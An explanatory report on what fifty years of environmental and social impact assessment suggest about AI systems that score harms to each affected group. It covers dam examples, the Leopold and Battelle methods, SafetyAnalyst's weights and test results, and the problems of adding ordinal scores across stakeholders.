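# What decades of impact assessment show about AI systems that score harms for each affected group

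## What impact assessment is and how AI came to be used for it

Impact assessment is the practice of forecasting how a proposed action will affect people and the environment before anyone decides whether to take it. Governments have required it since 1970 for dams, mines, roads, pipelines and other large projects. The legally required form for projects is environmental impact assessment (EIA), which produces a written environmental impact statement. Social impact assessment (SIA) covers effects on people's livelihoods, health, culture and communities, either as a chapter of an EIA or as a separate study.

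AI systems can now produce something that looks like an environmental impact assessment (EIA) in a few seconds. The system lists the groups that an action may affect (the stakeholders, whether or not anyone consulted them), gives the harm to each group a number or a rank, and in some versions adds the ratings into one total. This report calls the practice AI impact accounting. It is new, and few people have checked its forecasts against events, but researchers have checked a fair number of forecasts from EIA, which is more than fifty years old. Their findings give some idea of where AI impact accounting is likely to go wrong, and of where the two practices differ too much to compare.

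### The steps, with a dam as the example

Suppose a power company wants to dam a river. The reservoir would flood a valley where 400 people farm, and the dam would change the flow of water to fishing villages downstream. The company, called the developer in environmental impact assessment (EIA), needs a permit from a government authority, which will not decide until it has an assessment.

The authority begins with screening, which means deciding whether the project needs a full assessment. Many countries keep lists for this. For example, a dam above a certain height always needs a full assessment, while officials judge smaller dams case by case. Most projects drop out at this stage or get a shorter study.

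The next step is scoping, which fixes the effects, places, periods and groups that the assessment will cover. For a dam, this includes deciding whether to study the river all the way to the delta and whether to include the power line. Usually the developer's consultant (the firm hired to write the assessment) proposes a scope and the authority approves or amends it, in some countries after a public meeting. Scoping is supposed to keep the document short, but according to Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024), in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, it mostly doesn't, because a lawsuit over a missing topic costs far more than an unnecessary chapter. They cite an average of 700 pages for US statements, against a federal limit of 150, or 300 for unusually complex projects. They also cite almost 10,000 pages for a typical British offshore wind farm in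 2013. Even a document that long can overlook affected people, for example by including three chapters on fish but very little on the people who catch them.

The consultant's biologists, engineers and survey teams then record the baseline, which is the state of the river and the villages without the dam. The baseline is partly a forecast too. If the fish stock is already shrinking, someone has to estimate how far it would have shrunk without the dam, and that estimate determines how much of the later loss is attributed to the dam.

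Prediction is the step most people associate with an EIA. The consultant estimates how the dam would change the river, the fish and the villages, including how much less sediment the river would carry, how many households would have to move, and how far the catch would fall, perhaps by 30 percent. The consultant then judges significance, meaning whether each predicted effect is large or important enough to matter for the decision. A common method is to rate the size of the effect and the sensitivity of whatever it affects, then use a grid to combine the two into a significance rating. A 30 percent fall in catch might be rated "moderate" even though it could force a family that lives by fishing to leave. Judging significance is the step in an EIA that most resembles an AI system's harm scoring.

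The developer then promises mitigation, which means measures to prevent, reduce or compensate for the harm, such as a fish ladder, a minimum flow of water or new land for the farmers. The consultant usually rates the effects again on the assumption that these measures will work. The authority or the developer publishes a draft, the public has some weeks to comment, and the consultant revises the draft. Then the authority decides. Bond and colleagues stress that EIA is only a "decision-support tool".

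The last step is follow-up, in which somebody monitors the river after construction and compares the results with the predictions. A systematic comparison is called an ex-post audit. Bond and colleagues write that in most jurisdictions the process ends at the decision, even though the predictions were uncertain and developers rarely build exactly the design that the consultant assessed. The developer pays once, to get its permit, and the public is left with any harm that nobody foresaw.

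In most countries the developer chooses and pays the consultant, who does nearly all the work between screening and the decision. The United States is a partial exception because the federal agency is legally responsible for the impact statement. Even there, a contractor often writes it and the applicant often pays, and since 2023 the law has let a project's sponsor prepare it under the agency's supervision. The farmers and fishers comment in their own time and seldom have their own experts.

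An SIA of the same dam goes through the same steps, but the assessors have to find out who lives in the valley and who uses it seasonally, which households hold title to their land and which farm it by custom, and what each member of a household would lose. They can learn much of this only by asking. The social effects also start before the physical ones, because once news of a dam gets out, people stop repairing houses they expect to lose, and speculators turn up. A good SIA tends to finish as a negotiation over resettlement, compensation or a share of the revenue.

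### Where the practice came from, and what the law requires

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) began with the US National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. The Act requires the responsible agency to write a detailed statement for any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, covering the expected effects, unavoidable harms and alternatives. Private projects fall under the Act when they need federal money or a federal permit, so private companies have been part of the system almost from the start. Canada adopted a version in 1973 and Australia in 1974. A 1985 directive made EIA compulsory for members of the European Community, and in 1989 the World Bank began requiring it for the projects it finances. Almost all countries now require EIA.

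Social impact assessment (SIA) developed alongside environmental impact assessment, but more slowly and with weaker legal backing. An early landmark was Justice Thomas Berger's inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through Canada's Mackenzie Valley. Berger held hearings in dozens of northern communities, many of them Indigenous, and in 1977 recommended a ten-year delay so that land claims could be settled first. Professional guidelines for SIA followed in 1994 for the United States and in 2003 internationally.

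These laws usually require disclosure rather than a particular outcome. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court said that the Act prescribes a process and leaves the result to the agency. An agency may publish a finding that a dam will destroy a fishery and still approve the dam, although another law, such as one protecting an endangered species, may stop it. European law goes a little further by requiring the authority to take the assessment into account and give reasons for its decision, but the authority may still approve a harmful project.

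Disclosure is meant to improve officials' decisions by making them describe the harm in public. Bond and colleagues doubt that this works as intended. They argue that officials have too little attention to absorb such long documents, and that those who already favour a project will use the evidence selectively to support it. They describe their article as a thought piece based on experience and perception, so it offers informed testimony rather than measurement. Disclosure has still given the public some leverage, even though the law guarantees no outcome. Opponents of a US project can sue on the ground that its impact statement is inadequate, and a judge who agrees can send the statement back, which may delay the project for years. The Supreme Court reduced that leverage in 2025, when it told judges, in a case about a Utah railway for crude oil, to defer to agencies on how broad a statement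 must be.

### Assessments of AI systems

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) applied this model to government software in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, which they wrote for the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI. They proposed that public agencies assess automated decision systems before using them. They were concerned that agencies adopting such systems without a framework for accountability would lose track of how their own decisions are made. In an algorithmic impact assessment, people assess an AI system, usually by filling in a form.

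Canada's Treasury Board soon made algorithmic impact assessments compulsory for federal agencies. Agencies answer an online questionnaire, including whether the stakes of the decisions are very high and whether the effects are reversible. The software turns the answers into a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines the safeguards the agency must adopt. In the United States, a 2019 bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have required large companies to assess their own systems but let each company decide whether to publish the result.

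Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, compared these schemes with older kinds of impact assessment and distinguished impacts from harms. Harms happen to people, while an impact, as they use the term, is a measure that the parties to an assessment have agreed will stand in for a harm. An environmental impact assessment, for example, measures pollutants in a river, not the illness or ruined crops that follow. Such stand-ins are unavoidable, but organisations tend to pick what they can already count. One of the paper's examples is a model that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The model predicts whether the agency will receive another report about the child and whether it will place the child in foster care. Both are responses to suspected abuse rather than the abuse itself,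 so these measures miss a child whom nobody reports. *Assembling Accountability*, a longer report from the same group of researchers, published by the research institute Data & Society, describes the danger as a widening gap between "impacts-as-measured and harms-on-the-ground".

Metcalf and colleagues also argue, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, that an assessment makes nobody accountable unless it goes to a forum, a body that can judge it and compel changes. In EIA the authority is separate from the developer, but many other kinds of assessment lack this separation. When Facebook commissioned a consultancy in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, Facebook itself decided what to do about the findings. One impact listed in the report was that accounts spreading hate speech might go undetected. The report did not mention the flight of some 650,000 Rohingya refugees,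 to which critics said Facebook had contributed.

The claim about power is too strong if taken strictly, and some of the counterevidence is in the same paper. Facebook removed pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's army under pressure from the public and from the assessment. Outside researchers published tests showing that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and a follow-up found less bias in the systems they had named than in comparable systems they had not. Publicity can change what a company does even when nobody can compel it, but in those cases the company decides whether to respond and what counts as having fixed the problem.

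Metcalf and colleagues also describe a circularity that they call the assessor's regress. People judge whether an assessment has caught the important harms by checking it against the harms they know about, but they know about those harms because somebody assessed them. The researchers would resolve this through agreement among technical experts, regulators and the people affected. With a dam, people can also partly check the assessment by waiting ten years to see what happens. That is much harder with software that changes every few months.

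A second paper by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), adds the public as a third party that must be able to make the regulator do its job. The public does this through the courts for EIA, but mostly can't for AI, because US courts often fail to recognise harms done by software and because the companies hold the records. An AI company necessarily does most of the documenting, so it chooses what to document. It also has a reason not to look too closely, since it may be liable for dangers it knew about.

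There is little evidence on whether filling in the forms changes how people think. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, ran an 80-minute exercise with 38 students from a university course on AI and society. They put the students into teams of three or four and gave each student a role as a machine learning scientist, product manager or representative of the users. Each team completed one of three real templates (Canada's, one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft's) for one of two imaginary products, a lifelike video chatbot for general use or one for screening job applicants. The students answered the same questions before and after completing the template.

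Half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94, and the share of responsibility that students assigned to machine learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. These shifts are small, the class was small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no comparison group that discussed the product for 80 minutes without the template, so readers cannot tell the template's effect from that of the conversation.

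A better clue is that the new worries differed by template. Only five students came to list stereotyping among their top concerns, and all five had used Microsoft's form. Several who had used the US government's form began to worry about children. Each form had asked about the concern its users raised. People seem to look for the harms a form names, which is encouraging if the list is good, but the students did not think it was. One complained that the Canadian form never made them consider which subgroups the product might harm most. Several could not understand how its scores were calculated, and one pointed out that it gave credit for having an in-house procedure without specifying what the procedure should contain.

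The largest legal experiment with such forms has not started yet. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private providers of public services, and from firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system of the kinds the Act lists, they must describe how they will use it, which categories of people and groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to each, and what they will do if those harms occur. They must then notify a regulator of the results. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty, along with the others for these high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm White & Case says this amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026. Systems already in use by the new date are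 exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The same amendment lets organisations reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already write. It also instructs the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire, "including through an automated tool". The law does not specify how much of the analysis such a tool may do. A language model can list affected groups and the harms to each on request, so some organisations will probably use one to fill in the form.

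### Assessments by AI systems

AI impact accounting is assessment by an AI system, whatever is being assessed. It can overlap with algorithmic impact assessment, as when a model fills in a form about another model, but the two raise different questions. The question for an algorithmic impact assessment is whether people have examined the software properly, while for AI impact accounting it is whether the software's account of who gets hurt, and how badly, can be trusted.

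AI is used for impact assessment in three main ways. The first is to decide how an AI system itself should act. Before a chatbot answers a risky request, a model can list who might suffer or benefit from the answer. A research system named SafetyAnalyst does this, then adds up the results to decide whether the request is harmful. The assessment may lead directly to the action, without public comment or an official's review. The second use is drafting official assessments, which US agencies have begun to try for environmental reviews. Bond and colleagues expected AI to spread through environmental impact assessment and worried mainly about the data behind it. Four of the twelve potential problems that Bond and co-authors had identified in earlier work concerned the availability or management of data. The third use is rating companies. A model reads a firm's reports and news about it, then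 scores its effects on groups such as workers, customers and neighbours for investors or campaigners.

The research on EIA and SIA documents four kinds of failure that could carry over to all three. The most obvious is client influence, or consultant capture, in which an assessment favours the interests of whoever chooses and pays the assessor. The dam's consultant, for example, would like the power company to hire it again. A language model has no such incentive, but somebody still chooses the model, writes its instructions and can run it again if they dislike the answer.

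Scoping can leave out affected groups, such as herders who use the valley only in the dry season. A model trained on many documents may identify groups that a hurried consultant would miss, but it may equally repeat the omissions in those documents. Inaccurate predictions are harder to detect than omitted groups, because someone has to go back and measure the actual outcome, such as the fish catch.

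The fourth failure is hidden value judgements, which better data will not fix. Watkins, Moss and colleagues observe in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that deciding what counts as an impact is an ethical choice that puts some concerns and communities ahead of others. Calculating a total also requires choosing weights, the multipliers that set how much each kind of effect or each group counts. To compare the fishers' lost income with cheaper electricity for a city, someone has to decide how much of one offsets the other, or accept the software's default.

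## How harm scores are built and what adding them up assumes

The 1970 US law required federal agencies to find ways to account for environmental values that nobody had yet quantified, but it prescribed no method. Within about two years, the US Geological Survey published a grid that scores each harm separately and does not combine the scores. In the same period, Battelle, a research contractor, built a system that converts all harms into one unit and adds them up. Designers of AI systems that score harms face the same choice, and several have chosen to add the scores.

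### The Leopold matrix

*A Procedure for Evaluating Environmental Impact* (Leopold, Clarke and colleagues, 1971) presents a grid with 100 columns for actions that a project might involve, such as blasting or road building, and 88 rows for features of the environment, such as water quality or rare species. That makes 8,800 boxes, though early trials suggested that a typical project would need only 25 to 50 of them.

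The assessor writes two numbers from 1 to 10 in each box that matters. Magnitude is the scale of the effect, and importance is how much the effect matters in that place. For example, new bridges might cause a lot of bank erosion (a magnitude of 6 or more) along rivers that already carry so much sediment that the extra hardly matters (an importance of 1 or 2). Leopold and colleagues kept the two numbers separate because they thought magnitude could rest mostly on facts, while importance would depend on the assessor's values. With separate numbers, a reader who disagreed about the values could see exactly where.

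The method's test case was a proposed phosphate mine in a California national forest, in an area where the endangered California condor flies. In the condor's row, blasting, trucking and sulphur fumes each scored 5 for magnitude and 10 for importance. The excavation's effect on water quality scored 2 and 2. Reviewers could then ask the company how it would reduce the worst impacts. It might run its trucks at night, when condors don't fly, or lay mats over the ground before blasting. The mats might cut the blasting scores from 5 and 10 to 1 and 10.

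The method gives no total for the mine. Leopold and colleagues insisted that "no two boxes on any one matrix are precisely equatable", so a 5 for condors and a 5 for scenery can't be treated as equal amounts of harm. They did allow assessors to compare the same box across two designs for the same mine. They also warned against entering one harm twice. Harm to condors could go under "endangered species" or "rare and unique species", and they told assessors to pick one. A double entry matters more if the scores are added, because the total then counts the same harm twice.

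But they left spaces headed "computations" in the margins of the sheet for assessors who wanted to devise their own numerical rating.

### The Battelle system

The Battelle Environmental Evaluation System came out in 1972. Its sponsor was the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams and canals in the American West. Ponce, in *The Battelle Environmental Evaluation System for Water Resource Planning*, sets out how it works. The assessor measures or predicts 78 parameters, such as the oxygen dissolved in a river. For each parameter, a curve converts the measurement into a quality value, V, between 0 (very poor) and 1 (very good). Each parameter also has a fixed weight, w, and the 78 weights add up to 1,000. The impact of the project is the weighted quality of the environment with the project minus the weighted quality without it:

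EI = Σ (V with project × w) − Σ (V without project × w)

A positive result means the environment is better with the project than without it. The table shows the calculation for a dam, using five of the 78 parameters. The weights are Battelle's, the quality values are invented, and the other 73 parameters stay the same.

| Parameter | Weight | Quality without dam | Quality with dam | Change × weight |
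|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen | 31 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −6.2 |
| Commercial fisheries | 14 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −4.2 |
| Housing | 13 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −3.9 |
| Employment | 13 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +3.9 |
| Turbidity (muddiness) | 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 | +12.0 |
| Total | | | | +1.6 |

By this arithmetic, the dam slightly improves the environment, because mud settles in the reservoir and the river below runs clearer. The gain in employment exactly cancels the loss of housing. The system doesn't record whose housing it is, so the total doesn't show that farmers in the valley lose their houses while the jobs may go to construction workers from somewhere else.

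The weights strongly affect the total score, and according to Ponce they came from the value judgements of the development team. Water pollution gets 318 of the 1,000 points. Employment, housing and social interactions get 37 between them, and sport fish (14) count for slightly more than housing (13). Ponce writes that assessors should keep the weights constant once society has established them, since otherwise nobody could replicate an assessment, but society had not established these weights. One advantage of fixed weights is that a consultant can't adjust them to suit a particular dam.

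The Battelle team also added a rule that any parameter that gets much worse receives a "red flag" for closer study, whatever the total. An ecological parameter gets a major flag if it falls by more than 10 percent. For other parameters, the threshold is a fall of 30 percent or of 0.1 on the quality scale. In the example, oxygen, fisheries and housing would all get major flags despite the positive total.

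### SafetyAnalyst

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with much the same structure, except that a language model fills in the rows. To screen a request to a chatbot, the system assumes that the chatbot gives a full and helpful answer, then predicts the consequences.

The model first lists the stakeholders. For a question about what set off the Rwandan genocide, these include the user, survivors and their families, Rwandans at home and abroad, and historians. For each stakeholder, the model lists actions that might cause harm, choosing from a fixed set of categories such as deception or violence. For each action, it lists harmful effects from a set of 15 that includes death, lasting psychological damage, and the loss of an ecosystem.

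The model then gives each effect three labels. Likelihood is Low (under 30 percent), Medium (30 to 70 percent) or High (above 70 percent). Extent is Minor, Significant, Substantial or Major. Immediacy is immediate or downstream. The model does the same for benefits, and Li and colleagues call the result a harm-benefit tree.

Li and colleagues had five big models produce 18.5 million labels and other features for about 19,000 prompts, then trained a small model to imitate them. For a harmful request, the small model's tree lists 15 stakeholders on average, with about four harmful actions each and three or four effects per action, or roughly 200 harmful effects in all. The big models differed a good deal in how many stakeholders they listed. For harmful requests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 10.7 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 22.

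A separate formula turns the tree into one harmfulness score, H:

H = Σ (stakeholders) Σ (actions) Σ (effects) γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy)

Each W is a weight between 0 and 1, but benefits enter with a minus sign. The γ terms discount benefits and downstream effects. If H is above zero, the system classifies the request as unsafe.

The formula has 28 adjustable parameters. Sixteen are weights for the categories of harmful action. Two set the relative importance of the likelihood levels for harms, and three do the same for the extent levels. Five cover the likelihood and extent of benefits, and the last two are the discounts. Battelle's team had chosen its weights by discussion, but Li and colleagues used a computer to adjust the 28 numbers until the scores matched the safety labels on 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts as well as possible. The prompts came from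 WildJailbreak, an already labeled collection of mostly synthetic requests.

Some of the fitted values are odd if read as ethical judgments. A benefit counted 7.59 percent as much as a harm. Low-likelihood effects got a weight close to zero. Minor harms counted for almost nothing, but the three higher levels of extent all counted the same, even though "Significant" means reversible with effort and "Major" means catastrophic and irreversible. Defamation got the highest weight of any action, above harm to children.

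These weights are the numbers that best separate two sets of prompts, and Li and colleagues don't present them as moral truths. Li and colleagues suggest that the weights for benefits came out so low because whoever labelled the prompts gave too little credit to helpfulness. The odd weights may do little harm when filtering chatbot requests, but they would be a serious problem in an assessment of a dam. The chance that a dam will collapse is far below 30 percent, so a collapse would be labelled "Low" and add almost nothing to the total, however many people live downstream.

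### What the tests of SafetyAnalyst measured

Li and colleagues' main test compared SafetyAnalyst's verdicts with the safety labels on public sets of prompts. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2. The best of the specialised filters, WildGuard, averaged 71.7, and GPT-4, which the researchers simply asked for a verdict, averaged 81.6.

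The list of stakeholders and the 28 weights did not make the verdicts more accurate than those of a general model that uses neither. They do let people inspect and adjust the calculation, which Li and colleagues regard as the main advantage. The calculation takes about six seconds per prompt, compared with 0.22 seconds for WildGuard.

The average also overstates the performance of filters that readily label prompts harmful, because about nine in ten of the test prompts come from sets that contain only unsafe requests. A filter that rejected everything would score 100 on those sets. Only WildGuardTest mixes safe and unsafe prompts. On that test, SafetyAnalyst scored 90.9 on plain requests and 79.6 on requests written to trick the filter, slightly below GPT-4 on both.

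A further experiment shows that the severity ratings contribute little to F1. When the researchers shuffled the extent labels at random, so that a Major harm might become Minor and the reverse, F1 on plain requests from WildGuardTest fell only from 90.9 to 90.7, and it rose slightly on the other two sets they tried. Shuffling the likelihood labels lowered F1 much more, from 90.9 to 82.0. The extent result makes sense because the fitted weights treat the top three levels as equal. A high F1 is therefore no evidence that the system can tell a bad harm from a terrible one, which readers of a harm score most want to know.

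In the other test, Li and colleagues paid 126 workers on the online platform Prolific to judge whether the models' entries were plausible. For each entry, the workers saw the request, a stakeholder, an effect and its three labels. The percentages below are for SafetyAnalyst's own small model and exclude answers from workers who said they were unsure.

| What the workers judged | Harms: agreed (%) | Benefits: agreed (%) |
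|---|---|---|
| The effect on the stakeholder is plausible | 54.4 | 56.1 |
| The extent label is reasonable | 70.0 | 59.8 |
| The likelihood label is reasonable | 73.4 | 65.9 |
| The immediacy label is reasonable | 76.5 | 74.2 |

Workers agreed more with the system's choice of stakeholders, rating 76.5 percent of them at least somewhat plausible. Li and colleagues describe the results as broad agreement, which seems generous for the effects, because workers rejected nearly half of the harms that the system added up, even though "somewhat plausible" was enough to count as agreement. The big models were not reliably better, with agreement on their harmful effects ranging from 55.0 percent for GPT-4o to 72.1 percent for Gemini.

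Neither test compares scores with measured outcomes, because nobody followed up on answered requests to find out who got hurt and how badly. That would be very hard to do with a chatbot, and matching labels is a reasonable goal for a filter. But the evidence so far is about whether the scores agree with people's opinions about requests, so it's still unknown whether the harms happen.

### Splitting a group, or leaving one out

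Adding up harms by stakeholder makes the total depend on how the model divides people into groups. Li and colleagues give a worked case that happens to show this. A user asks how phishing scams work. The total comes to −0.05, so the system correctly classes the request as safe, but only just. Among the largest benefits are two for "businesses and organizations", worth −0.13 each. In one of them, firms use the answer to teach their customers about phishing, and in the other they use it to improve their awareness programmes. These are close to being the same benefit. Take one away and the total becomes +0.08, which makes the request unsafe. (Both benefits are bigger than a plain 7.59 percent multiplier would allow, so that percentage is presumably a ratio calculated in some other way.)

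The dam shows the problem more starkly. All the numbers in this table are invented. Harms are positive and benefits negative, as in SafetyAnalyst.

| How the model lists the groups | Farmers | Fishers | City electricity users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Farmers split into owners and tenants | +0.5 and +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Fishers left out | +0.5 | (none) | −0.9 | −0.4 |
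| City users split into households and firms | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 and −0.9 | −1.0 |

The dam and the people are the same in every row. Splitting the farmers into two groups changes the dam's rating from acceptable to harmful, because each half still loses its land and so scores +0.5. Splitting the city users makes the dam look ten times better than it first did. Averaging the scores instead of adding them wouldn't help, since dividing by the number of groups never changes whether the result is above or below zero.

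Leaving the fishers out has the same effect on the total as finding that the dam does them no harm. A reader may notice that a chapter is missing from a written assessment, but can't tell from a total alone that a group was left out. SafetyAnalyst made a similar mistake when Li and colleagues gave it a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under a year old. Honey can give infants botulism, but the system listed no physical harm to them, so that harm added nothing to the score.

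Multiplying each group's harm by the number of people in it would fix the problem, because two groups of 200 farmers would then add up to the same harm as one group of 400. SafetyAnalyst can't do that multiplication because none of its 28 parameters represents group size. The extent labels include words such as "isolated" and "widespread", but they mix how far a harm spreads with how severe and permanent it is.

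None of the 28 parameters is for a particular stakeholder either. Li and colleagues say in their introduction that users can adjust the weights to make some stakeholders count more, and they suggest that a business might raise the weight on financial loss, which is a type of effect. The general framework would allow both adjustments, but someone would first have to add new parameters to the formula.

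### What goes wrong when ranks become numbers

Even when the groups and head counts are right, adding the harm scores may not be meaningful. Labels such as Minor, Significant, Substantial and Major form an ordinal scale, which ranks harms but doesn't give the distance between levels. The step from Minor to Significant may not equal the step from Substantial to Major.

People often number levels such as Minor, Significant, Substantial and Major from 1 to 4 and add them up, which treats the steps between them as equal. Suppose a power company is choosing between two sites for a dam, and three groups live near each. At site A, one group suffers a Major harm and the other two suffer Minor ones. At site B, one group suffers a Substantial harm and the other two suffer Significant ones. With the usual numbering, A scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and B scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so B is worse. But if a Major harm,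 losing one's home and livelihood, is much worse than anything below it, the levels could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and 10. Then A scores 12 and B still scores 7, so A is worse. Both numberings are consistent with the labels, because the labels only put the levels in order.

Some sites can still be ranked whatever numbers the levels are given. When two sites have the same number of groups, one can count, for each level, how many groups are at that level or worse. Site A has more groups at Major (one against none), but site B has more at Significant or worse (three against one), so which site is worse depends on the numbering. At a third site, C, one group suffers a Major harm, one a Significant harm and one a Minor harm. C has at least as many groups as A in every count and more at Significant or worse (two against one), so it is worse than A under every numbering that keeps the levels in order.

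Researchers who study happiness have the same difficulty, because they treat answers on a scale from 0 to 10 as if the steps were equal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) offers a way to check which findings hold without that assumption. In US survey data from 2008 to 2017, no renumbering that kept the answers in order could reverse the link between unemployment and how people rated their lives. But making the steps very slightly unequal made the difference between white and other respondents statistically insignificant. An AI system could run a similar check on its own totals and report when its conclusion depends on how the scale is numbered.

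Multiplying ranks causes similar trouble. Risk matrices, which combine a rank for likelihood with a rank for severity, are common in industry and resemble the grids consultants use to rate significance. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) cites a proof that no such matrix can be fully consistent with the underlying risks. This is partly because each level covers a wide range. On SafetyAnalyst's scale, chances of 1 percent and 29 percent are both Low, while 31 percent is Medium.

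Adding up scores across affected groups predates AI scoring. Arvidsson (2019) describes how assessors of consumer products score a company's conduct on social topics from +2 to −2, combine the scores into one for each stakeholder group, and can then weight the group scores and add them into a single total.

### AI Harmonics

To avoid this problem, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that a measure of harm should use only the order of severity, because people can often agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing on how much worse. They want to decide which categories of AI harm, such as physical or reputational, most need attention. Unlike SafetyAnalyst, *AI Harmonics* starts from past incidents. Its data are 816 expert annotations of incidents in a public database of AI failures and controversies, each recording the kind of harm and the group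 that suffered it.

The researchers first rank the nine stakeholder groups by severity. In the demonstration, artists and content creators rank lowest and the general public highest, with workers in the middle. For each category of harm, the researchers calculate each group's share of the annotations. They then plot a curve, adding the groups in order from lowest-ranked to highest. Each group moves the curve right by its share of the annotations and up by one ninth. The area under the curve, between 0 and 1, is the category's score. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms lowest, at 0.51.

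Vei and colleagues say that the score depends only on the order of the groups. The algebra suggests otherwise. If M is the number of groups, the area under the curve works out as:

score = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ M

Averaging ranks means numbering the groups 1 to 9 and treating the steps between them as equal. Suppose half the incidents in one category affect the lowest group and half affect the highest, so the average rank is 5. In another category every incident affects the sixth group, so the average is 6 and the second category looks worse. If the highest group were numbered 20 instead of 9, the first category's average would be 10.5 and it would look worse. The height of the curve therefore still depends on the assumption of equal steps.

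A bigger problem is that the ranking applies to groups rather than to what happens to them. In the demonstration's order, an injury to an artist counts for less than an injury to a member of the general public, even if the artist's injury is fatal. Vei and colleagues stress that their order is only illustrative and that users should supply their own. But the score depends heavily on the order. When they tried the most and least favourable orders, the score for physical harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86.

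They also report that the ranking of categories hardly changed when they randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, or when they deleted up to 80 percent of the annotations. Both results are useful, but swapping neighbours is a mild test, because people who disagree about whether vulnerable groups or governments should come first may disagree by more than one place.

### Whose losses count for more

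Multiplying each group's harm by its head count can also hide how much each person is affected. Suppose the dam costs 400 farmers $1,000 a year each, a loss of $400,000, and saves a million city residents 50 cents a year each, a gain of $500,000. The simple sum is a net gain of $100,000 a year. But losing $1,000 a year would be a disaster for a poor farming family, while hardly anyone in the city would notice saving 50 cents.

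Economists sometimes deal with this through distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when it goes to or comes from a poorer person. A common formula is:

weight = (average income ÷ the group's income)^e

The exponent e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If e is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If e is 1, farmers with half the average income get a weight of 2, so their loss counts as $800,000. If the city residents have average incomes, the dam then has a net loss of $300,000. Any weight above 1.25 for the farmers reverses the result.

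Some economists object that a government should choose the project with the largest total gain and compensate the losers separately. This is a sound objection if someone actually pays the farmers. Distribution was already a concern in dam planning by the 1970s. *Socio-Economic Considerations in Water Resources Planning* (Biswas, 1973) listed regional income redistribution among the objectives that had been added to economic efficiency, and *Water Plan Ranking and the Public Interest* (1976) argued for involving citizens directly in choosing the weights.

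Weights can also favor stakeholders with more influence. *Lark* (2025) describes an AI system that chooses between strategies by combining stakeholders' rankings. A strategy earns points for each place it stands above the bottom of a stakeholder's list, multiplied by that stakeholder's influence. The system uses rankings to avoid measuring how much each person gains or loses, but each step up a list adds the same number of points, so this method also assumes the steps are equal. If the weights followed real-world influence, the power company would count for more than the farmers it displaces.

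An AI judge that isn't told how much weight to give each group still has to balance them, and it may do so inconsistently. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested this with travel plans for groups of two to eight people who wanted different things. They wrote 55 variants of each of 60 plans, changing the wording and the order in which travellers were discussed but not the content. Three AI models scored the variants. For medium and good plans, the variance in scores between variants of the same plan nearly doubled as the group grew from two people to eight. With eight people, it was 2.6 times the variance from repeating the same question.

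Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models, gave steadier results for large groups when it scored each traveller separately and the scores were averaged with equal weights. With eight travellers, the variance was 0.72, compared with 1.57 when the model gave a single overall score, but with two travellers the overall score was steadier. When the model chose its own weights, they changed from one variant to the next. These changes explained only 2 to 7 percent of the variation on average, but they matter most where people fare very differently. For example, two groups with harms of 0.9 and 0.1 have a weighted total of 0.50 with equal weights and 0.58 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, whereas two groups with harms of 0.5 each have a total of 0.50 either way.

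Zheng and colleagues conclude that the weights for scoring travel plans should be fixed before the model receives any of the options. Ponce recommends the same for the Battelle system, which uses the same arithmetic to score dams.

### One total or a table by group

The best argument for a single total is that somebody has to decide. An authority with three possible dam sites, or a chatbot with a second to respond, needs more than a list of 22 stakeholders. Without a written total, officials will add up the harms in their heads, using weights that nobody else can see. Writing the weights down lets critics challenge them and lets an authority treat different projects consistently. The results from Zheng and colleagues support this, since overall judgements made without stated weights became less stable as the number of people grew. Readers could notice the problem with the phishing example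 only because Li and colleagues published their weights and calculations.

One argument for a table with a row for each group is that a total lets one group's gain cancel another's loss. In the city residents' example, the farmers lose $1,000 each whether the total is positive or negative, but a reader who sees only the total won't know that. Some losses, such as the flooding of a burial ground, may also have no sensible exchange rate with money or electricity. Li and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that simply adding up harms and benefits "will not be ultimately sufficient for safe decision-making", and their list of unsolved problems includes values that have no common measure and harms that are hard to quantify.

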